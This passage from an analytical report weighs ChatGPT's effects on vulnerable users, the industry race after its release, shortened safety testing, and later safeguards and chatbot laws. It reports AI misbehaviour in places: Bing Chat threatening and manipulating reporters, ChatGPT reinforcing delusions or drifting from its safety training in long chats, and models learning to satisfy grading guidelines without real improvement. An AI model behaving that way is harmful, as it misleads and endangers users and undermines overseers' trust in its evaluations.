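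The two assumptions also depend on each other, because both depend on what counts as a bad reply. Bad replies are common and very few are lethal if the term includes every reply that omits a helpline, but they are rare and much more dangerous if it means encouraging someone to die. Combining the high frequency from the first definition with the high risk of death from the second would produce a large but meaningless total.

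The calculation leaves out delusions, violence against others and suicidal people whom the detector misses. It also leaves out lives saved. If 1% of the 1.2 million get a bad reply, about 1.19 million get an acceptable one. If one in a million acceptable replies prevents a death, they save about 1.2 lives a week. That would cancel the harm in the original example, even though the average benefit of an acceptable reply is only one-hundredth of the average harm of a bad one. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) argues that even marginal effects on individuals could be profound across a population, which applies to benefits as well as harms.

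The answer wouldn't be visible in national statistics, because 62 deaths are less than 0.01% of the world's suicides in a year, and even 6,240 are less than 1%.

The same assumptions give smaller totals for ChatGPT's early days. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and with that many users the estimate falls from 62 deaths to about 8. But the early models may have given bad replies more often.

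### Evidence that chatbots help

The most relevant trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT itself. It randomly assigned 147 adults to nine sessions with a purpose-built therapy chatbot, nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, or nothing. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the lawsuits. After three weeks, the 60 people in the ChatGPT group were less depressed than the 43 who got nothing, by 0.44 standard deviations on a standard questionnaire. An effect that size means the average person in the ChatGPT group would be doing better than about two-thirds of the group that got nothing. The purpose-built chatbot had about the same effect.

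This result is tentative. ChatGPT had no significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression. The researchers treated the ChatGPT comparison as exploratory and didn't correct for testing four outcomes, and the positive result (*P* = .02) wouldn't be significant after the usual corrections. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better.

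The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, which ruled out many of the people most at risk. No one reported an adverse event, but a harm that affects one person in 50 could easily fail to appear in a group of 60.

The other trials mostly concern products built for therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thought patterns. Across 1,301 participants, depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups, while anxiety hardly changed. The first trial of this kind tested Woebot, a scripted bot, on college students for two weeks and found an effect of about the same size, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

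These results make it plausible that ChatGPT helps with mild depression, since it can teach the same exercises. They provide little evidence about its safety, because ChatGPT can spend four hours elaborating on a delusion and a scripted bot can't. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usefulness and safety of general-purpose models in mental health care as still uncertain.

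The evidence that chatbots prevent suicides is much thinner. The 30 students who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide were using a companion app. The evidence for ChatGPT is mainly anecdotes. Altman told Carlson that he hears all day about lives it has saved, but people who feel that a product saved them are far more likely to write to its maker than people it failed. Public records have the opposite bias, because someone who calls a doctor after a good conversation with ChatGPT doesn't file a lawsuit or become a case report.

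### Help that people would not otherwise have had

How much good a chatbot does also depends on what its users would have done without it. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive even minimally adequate treatment, and that waits for mental-health services average more than three months. For someone on a waiting list, the alternative to ChatGPT may be a search engine or no help at all. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Powell (2026) describes a survey by a researcher who similarly says that chatbots might help fill the shortage of clinicians, provided their advice is sound.

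Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, have turned to it for help with their mental health, according to *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026).

It is less clear that chatbots reach people whom nobody else is helping. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 24,000 secondary-school students in England. Only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those students also got help from friends, family or professionals. It is reassuring that so few relied on a chatbot alone, but about two-thirds still wanted more support.

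Health information is probably the more widespread benefit. ChatGPT's answers to public-health questions were already mostly sound in December 2022, and a decent answer in the middle of the night is useful even to people who have a doctor. But researchers have measured the quality of answers far more often than what people did next. Opinion surveys don't supply that missing evidence. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that in June 2026, more American adults thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought they help. Most respondents, however, can only have been guessing about other people's experiences.

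### What would give a net figure?

To get a net figure, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without the assistant, and for rare outcomes the groups would have to be very large. About 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate, researchers would need roughly 16 million people in each group for a year. Suicide attempts are more common, at about 1% of adults a year in the English survey, so detecting a 10% change in attempts would take about 160,000 people per group, compared with the 60 people in Kuta and colleagues' study.

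OpenAI could run a comparison of that size, because it can give a new model to a random share of its users before the rest. It would also need to learn what happened to them, through surveys or, with their consent, links to health records. The comparison would show whether one version of ChatGPT was safer than another, but not whether people are better off with ChatGPT than without it. To find that out, researchers could randomly offer an assistant to some of the people on a waiting list for therapy and follow everyone on the list for a year or more.

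Researchers could also ask people admitted with a first episode of psychosis how they had used chatbots in the months before it began, and ask similar people who hadn't fallen ill the same questions. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians consider asking patients about chatbots and calls for long-term population studies. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that no surveillance data were available as of September 2026, so it relied on 185 accounts that people had volunteered.

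Linking conversations to medical records would also combine two of the most private kinds of data. Many users would refuse, perhaps especially those with the most to hide from an employer or a parent, so even a very large study could miss some of the people at greatest risk.

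## Did the release of ChatGPT start a race that weakened safety testing?

Even a perfect count of the people ChatGPT harmed and helped would leave out its effect on other companies. If its success led Google and Microsoft to release their own models sooner and check them less, it could have raised the risk of a catastrophe years later from a model OpenAI had no part in building, even if ChatGPT itself had never given anyone a bad answer. OpenAI couldn't undo that effect by fixing ChatGPT, because the fix wouldn't make its rivals slow down.

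Even a tiny change in that risk would matter a great deal. If the release raised the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by one in 100,000, the expected loss would be about 80,000 lives, more than ten times the highest yearly total given above for deaths from bad replies. That probability is invented, and nobody can measure the real one. The release could even have lowered the risk, if it frightened governments into acting sooner. But the size of the possible loss is why someone can think that ChatGPT did its users little harm and still think the release was a mistake. OpenAI itself named an unsafe race as a reason to change course.

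### Google's "code red"

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, years before ChatGPT, but judged it too risky to release to the public, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report from April 2023. Meta was bolder and released Blenderbot in August 2022, but its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people found it boring "because it was made safe". That November, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that summarised scientific research, after three days of criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) adds that some Google staff blamed the company's slowness on fear of bad publicity.

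ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. Within a month, Google's management had reportedly declared a "code red"; SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed the story on 22 December. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved teams from across the company onto AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. Pichai later said he wasn't the one who used the phrase, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that he didn't deny the code red had happened.

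The change affected Google's safety reviewers that same December. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Google also proposed a "green lane" for faster reviews.

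Google announced its assistant, Bard, in February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard's answer wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day (Olson, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, 2023). Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors, according to Fortune (2023).

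Investors had just punished Google for a trivial mistake about astronomy, and its own staff were finding much worse ones. One employee who tried Bard before launch wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba advice would probably cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the *New York Times* that she removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to the document, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, with disclaimers.

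Google did test Bard, and the tests found dangerous answers, but after ChatGPT's release a bad result no longer stopped a launch. The reviewers' concerns seem to have been justified, since three months later the Center for Countering Digital Hate got harmful answers from Bard to half of its plain prompts about eating disorders. Gennai's team had also noted that chatbots could hurt people who became emotionally attached to them, so at least one large developer had foreseen that problem before it opened its assistant to the public.

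The earlier caution also had drawbacks. Before the code red, some Google engineers could barely access the company's best models. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager, said he saw positive changes coming out of the code red.

### Bing Chat's first weeks

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. When an Associated Press reporter asked about its past mistakes, the chatbot compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying them to a 1990s murder, according to O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?*. It tried to convince a *New York Times* reporter that he didn't love his spouse. It also told a user that February 2023 came before December 2022 and that the user was confused, according to ABC 17 News.

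Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, and wrote that a product like this couldn't be built "solely in the lab". The Decoder (2023) reported that by 18 February Microsoft had capped chats at five messages a session and 50 a day.

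This seems largely to fit the argument for early release, since a limited group of users found a fault and the company contained it within two weeks. But Microsoft had already tried a prototype in India, and it isn't clear how much the company had learned there about the hostility. The Associated Press also got hostile replies after only a handful of questions, so Microsoft probably didn't need users in 169 countries to find the fault. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic output and called it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had dropped those guardrails.

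ChatGPT's success did not cause all of this. Microsoft's ethicists raised concerns about the company's planned chatbot in the spring of 2022. That summer Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October the company moved most of one large ethics team to other groups. ChatGPT's release on 30 November then seems to have added urgency. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things they could fix later. He was making the argument for early release without its premise that the failures do little damage.

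### Helen Toner's account

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published a report on these events through CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. Their report was about costly signals, which are promises that people have reason to believe because the sender loses something by making or breaking them.

One of their case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a long document on GPT-4's risks, which specialists liked. The three authors thought it mostly failed as a signal of caution because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT used a model that other OpenAI customers already had, which is presumably why OpenAI saw no need for similar testing. But the launch led competitors to speed up or get around their internal reviews. Anthropic held back Claude until another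 company had released something comparable, and gave up the revenue it might have earned in the meantime. The authors presented the delay as a way to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

"Decoding Intentions" matters mainly because Helen Toner co-wrote it while serving on OpenAI's board. It describes the same events inside Google as the press reports. Its Anthropic example also supports a more pessimistic conclusion than the paper's. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back didn't prevent the rush, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

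### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks?

In early 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, blamed RLHF for the arms race in a comment under Christiano's essay. He and Christiano then gave numerical estimates of the effect.

Habryka thought that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, mostly because of how Google and Microsoft reacted. Christiano at first called that unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be a rise of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the whole effect of the release was one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

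Suppose AI investment doubles every two years. A lasting 5% rise in investment then means the industry reaches every later level of spending about seven weeks early, and a 2% rise means about three weeks early. Progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on research that extra funding does little to accelerate. If the rise lasts only a year, the effect is smaller still.

Habryka's estimate was larger. He argued that the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and so did three to five times as much to speed up its arrival. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka then raised his estimate further to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than anyone expected.

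The numbers reflect a disagreement about how much particular events matter in history. Christiano thinks they matter less than fundamentals, and that the public was going to find out how good language models had become anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the public shock forward by about 15 weeks and sped up research by less, since the laboratories hadn't been waiting for the public.

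Habryka thinks the race was less inevitable. He pointed out that in the year and a half before ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. Earlier chatbots partly support his view. Blenderbot and Galactica both reached the public in 2022, and neither started a race. If anything, large companies learned from them that releasing a chatbot leads to embarrassment.

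Christiano's range is more plausible for timing alone, given Microsoft's plans. Bing Chat launched ten weeks after ChatGPT, but Nadella had set the plans for it in motion the previous summer, and a Microsoft challenge to Google's search business would surely have alarmed Google by itself. Microsoft might have been slower or more timid without ChatGPT's success, but a delay of a year or more seems unlikely.

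Habryka's larger worry was that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors, less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and big enough to make regulation difficult. What happened to Google's reviewers fits his concern about carelessness. On regulation, another commenter replied that large companies often welcome it because they can afford compliance costs that small rivals can't.

### What the money shows

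According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 amount. The increase of over $20 billion was twice Habryka's figure. But private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so some of the money probably came from other kinds of AI. The index doesn't cover Google's internal spending, where Habryka expected most of the increase. It does include investment in OpenAI, which Microsoft had been funding since 2019.

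Spending has since grown a great deal. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had predicted nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT for that year.

That doesn't settle the argument about weeks, because the boom could have started a little later and been just as large. The more investors wanted this technology, the more likely it is that somebody else would soon have shown it to them. Christiano had suggested asking how much spending the release brought forward, and by how long. Bringing forward a boom worth $100 billion a year by four weeks adds about $8 billion to the total spent by any later date, so Habryka's $10 billion and the top of Christiano's range are nearly the same estimate.

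### Did OpenAI's own tests get shorter?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months. A *Washington Post* investigation, carried by the Sun Journal, revealed that in the spring of 2024 the company's staff squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. Employees were invited to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them told the newspaper.

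OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been long enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had booked evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that they would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the new one produced alarming results. The team member still thought it was "not the best way to do it", and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

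GPT-4o also received testing outside that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside testers who worked with versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, after it. The testing that OpenAI compressed into a week was its new procedure for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Another month of that procedure would probably not have revealed the kind of conversation that the Raine lawsuit describes.

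In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, to assess OpenAI's most powerful models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. One tester called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI responded that it had automated many of its tests and ran them on nearly final versions of the models.

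Automation partly justifies shorter testing periods. A computer can put more questions to a model in an afternoon than a team of people could in a month, and a small update needs less checking than a new model, so six months for GPT-4 and a few days for a 2025 model can't be compared directly. But automated tests only check for problems somebody has already thought of. Testers who find something unexpected need time to work out what it means, and the company needs time to fix it. Testing a nearly final version also doesn't show whether the last changes matter.

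Competition was probably one reason for the hurry. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The revised framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, under conditions that include a public announcement and a check that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

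The connection to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gets weaker with each year, though. Google, Anthropic and Meta all had strong models by 2024, and they would have been competing with OpenAI by then even if ChatGPT had come out six months later. The release contributed a good deal to how Google treated its reviewers in early 2023, but it is much harder to blame for one bad week in May 2024.

### Did the shock also make AI safer?

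Defenders of the release can reply that it drew the attention of governments as well as competitors. By early April 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders had called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT, and President Biden had said that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. That summer, leading developers promised the White House that they would test new models rigorously. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute.

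Some of these gains were fragile. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI, but within about a year it had moved the team's members to other parts of the company. The promise to the White House was voluntary, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the testing procedure it had drawn up. California didn't pass its binding transparency law, SB 53, until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls even that law relatively light.

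By July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had received the US government's go-ahead before widely releasing their most powerful models, which Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) says would have been unthinkable months earlier. An executive order had asked companies to give the government access up to 30 days before they shared such models with trusted partners. The order said it did not create compulsory licensing, but days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, according to Internet Governance Project (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach changeable and no win for security. The government introduced these controls in response to what models could do in 2026, so little of the credit for them belongs to ChatGPT's release in 2022.

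Using this reply together with Christiano's also creates a problem. If the public was going to discover language models by March 2023 anyway, the alarm would have come then too, and the release would have brought regulation and safety funding forward by weeks, just as it did the race. Crediting ChatGPT with the whole political response means also giving it a share of the blame for the whole race.

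### Agreeing to slow down

A company may hurry even if all its competitors would rather take their time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies split a $10 billion market equally if they launch together, but that one that skips three months of testing and launches first gets $8 billion. Skipping the tests earns a company $8 billion instead of $5 billion if its rival does them, and $5 billion instead of $2 billion if its rival skips them too. Both therefore skip the tests, and each earns $5 billion, the same as if both had done them.

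Companies do sometimes pause work over safety concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 over its hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had recently disclosed breaches of its own and stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a company that pauses alone cannot be sure its rivals will do the same, which is the usual reason for wanting an agreement.

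On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

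OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick a week earlier, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing his company's scores and offering to collaborate. He warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

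A limit on perplexity would not have stopped ChatGPT's release. Its underlying model was already on sale, and the further training that made it a good assistant was not meant to improve its text prediction. The race began with a free product that people liked. To prevent that, companies would have had to agree on when to release products, and such agreements between rivals can raise problems under competition law.

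The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

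## What safeguards followed harm to vulnerable users, and do they work?

Pauses and industry agreements affect future models, but people who already use a chatbot depend on changes to the product. Companies and governments have mostly made those changes after someone was hurt.

| Date | What prompted it | Measure | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tests and press reports about risks to children and fragile adults | Order to stop processing Italian Replika users' data | Italy's data-protection authority |
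| March 2023 | Death of a Belgian user | Crisis message in Chai | Chai |
| March–April 2023 | A data leak at ChatGPT and its lack of age checks | Four-week block in Italy | Italy's data-protection authority |
| October 2024 | Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death | Crisis pop-ups, a notice after an hour's use, tighter filters for minors | Character.AI |
| December 2024 | A further lawsuit by families in Texas | Separate model for teenagers | Character.AI |
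| August 2025 | Reports of delusions and dependence | Break reminders in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| September–October 2025 | Lawsuit over Adam Raine's death | Parental controls, crisis routing, retrained model | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Concern about AI companions | First companion-chatbot law takes effect | New York |
| November 2025 | Lawsuits and questions from regulators | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Character.AI |
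| January 2026 | Deaths of Setzer and other teenagers | SB 243 takes effect | California |
| January 2026 | Lawsuit over Adam Raine's death | Age prediction in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Continuing lawsuits and criticism | ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Adam Raine's death | Adam's Law signed, with duties from July 2027 | California |
| October 2026 | Concern about children's use of chatbots | Second law signed, in force from January 2027 | New York |

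Italy acted first because it could use existing data-protection law. ChatGPT returned there in April 2023 after OpenAI added privacy options and asked users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. A child could pass this check by lying. In 2025, the Italian authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million and found that Replika's age checks still had serious gaps two years after its original order.

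### How the main safeguards work

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with support, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). If a user expresses suicidal intent, the model should suggest professional help and give a local contact, such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Separate programs called classifiers check replies and block those that break the rules. OpenAI admitted that classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is and let through replies they should have blocked.

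The model's own training can also weaken during a long conversation, so ChatGPT might give a helpline number at first but break its rules many messages later. ChatGPT can miss other kinds of danger too. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as a joke, or encourage the idea by exploring it with interest.

Since September 2025, OpenAI has automatically routed conversations that show signs of acute distress to a model it considers safer. The user sees an ordinary reply, perhaps in a different tone. The system may miss these signs when a person hints at suicide or presents it as fiction. It can also switch models on people who are in no danger. That September, some subscribers complained that OpenAI was moving them off GPT-4o without telling them.

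A small team at OpenAI reviews conversations involving threats to other people and can ban the account or, if the danger is imminent, call the police. As of August 2025, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

After a long session, ChatGPT shows a dismissible message suggesting a break. This has almost no downside and may help someone who has lost track of time, but it is unlikely to do much for a person who stays up all night because the conversation seems more important than sleep.

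Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI's parental controls let the parent block ChatGPT during "quiet hours", switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In August 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to eating disorders, while limiting how much of the conversation parents learn about. The controls work only if the parent knows that the child uses ChatGPT, and the child agrees to link the accounts and doesn't open another one. They are probably more likely to reach families that already talk to each other.

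**Age prediction.** ChatGPT estimates from a person's use of the service whether they are under 18. iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI planned to apply the under-18 settings whenever the system was unsure. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, a verification company, according to *OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT*.

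Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 million of 800 million users are under 18, and that the system flags 90% of them as well as 5% of adults. It would give the teenage version to 72 million teenagers and 36 million adults, and leave 8 million teenagers with the adult version. OpenAI could identify more of those 8 million by flagging users on weaker evidence, but it would then misjudge more adults.

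Since August 2026, OpenAI has provided ChatGPT for Teens to users its system judges to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) lists rules against romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, and implying that ChatGPT has feelings. These rules address how ChatGPT relates to users, which helpline messages do not. But they apply only to teenagers, and many of the people in the lawsuits over delusions were adults.

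### OpenAI's before-and-after scores

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, after working with more than 170 clinicians. The company then tested the August and October versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. It used an automated grader to check whether each reply followed its guidelines. Clinicians separately compared the new version with the older GPT-4o.

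| Area | August GPT-5, automated score | October GPT-5, automated score | Fall in poor replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Judging by the automated scores, failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians also saw a clear but much smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with an older model.

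OpenAI's estimates are hard to reconcile with the clinicians' findings. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. It estimated that the October update then cut poor replies in real conversations about psychosis and mania by another 65%. Combined, those reductions would be about 74% since GPT-4o (0.75 × 0.35 is about 0.26), but the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. They were judging especially hard conversations, which may explain part of the gap.

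Part of the jump in the automated scores may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were giving poor answers, and warns that the error rates therefore don't represent ordinary use. This selection also exaggerates improvement. Suppose two models each fail in one conversation out of ten, but in different ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, though neither is safer.

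OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to grade it. Training on the guidelines is sensible, but a model can learn to satisfy them without getting much better at situations they don't describe.

The addendum also includes two self-harm tests that OpenAI had before the August launch. The failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7% when users expressed intent, and from 19.5% to 11% when they asked for instructions. Both rates fell by a little under half, close to what the clinicians saw. So the update probably removed about half of ChatGPT's bad replies in hard cases, which is a real achievement for a few months' work but less than the headline scores suggest.

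### What outsiders found in 2026

Tests by other groups in 2026 were less encouraging. In Stamatis and colleagues' tests, harmful answers about suicide and self-harm rose sharply after GPT-5 and then fell only partway back. The tests didn't include ChatGPT's classifiers and routing, which might have caught some of these answers, but the results suggest that an improvement in one version may not last into the next.

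In Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, GPT-5.5 received at least one flag in nearly half of its conversations. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's scores, because a model that erred in only 3% of its replies would make at least one mistake in about 46% of 20-reply conversations. OpenAI estimated that its October models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, but it didn't specify whether it was counting replies or whole conversations.

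The Youth AI Safety Institute's testing of teenagers' accounts comes closest to checking the product as families use it, and in those tests some protections worked less well after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Oregon's attorney general has since alleged that users can easily bypass the teenage version's safeguards, and that it didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI promises alerts only in limited high-risk situations, so it might not intend to send one after a single question. If so, parents may overestimate the protection they have.

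### The companion-chatbot laws

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

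The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to maintain and publish a similar crisis protocol, and to send reminders every three hours to users they know are minors. An injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The three-hour interval is so long that a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night would never get either state's recurring reminder that it isn't human. Most attached users already know this anyway, as Replika's users did when they mourned their chatbots.

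Whether these laws cover ChatGPT depends on how they define a companion. California's definition includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, except bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT can meet those needs and sustain such a relationship, and it has many uses beyond the exempt ones, so the law probably covers it. New York exempts systems that people use *primarily* for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, since most people use it for practical tasks.

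SB 243 also gave companies a reason not to check users' ages, because its extra duties towards minors applied only if the operator knew that a user was a minor. Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces those provisions. Operators will have to request an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, which should be less intrusive than inferring age from private conversations.

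From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits. According to California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, they must also:

- notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm;
- set default limits on time and on the chatbot's memory that only a parent can change;
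- take reasonable measures against excessive flattery and against replies that isolate a child from family and friends.

The risk assessment is a step towards the pre-release review that Marcus proposed to senators in 2023, though companies will assess their own products and auditors will check their compliance. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). In 2025 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). No company could honestly guarantee that for a language model, so the bill might have amounted to a ban.

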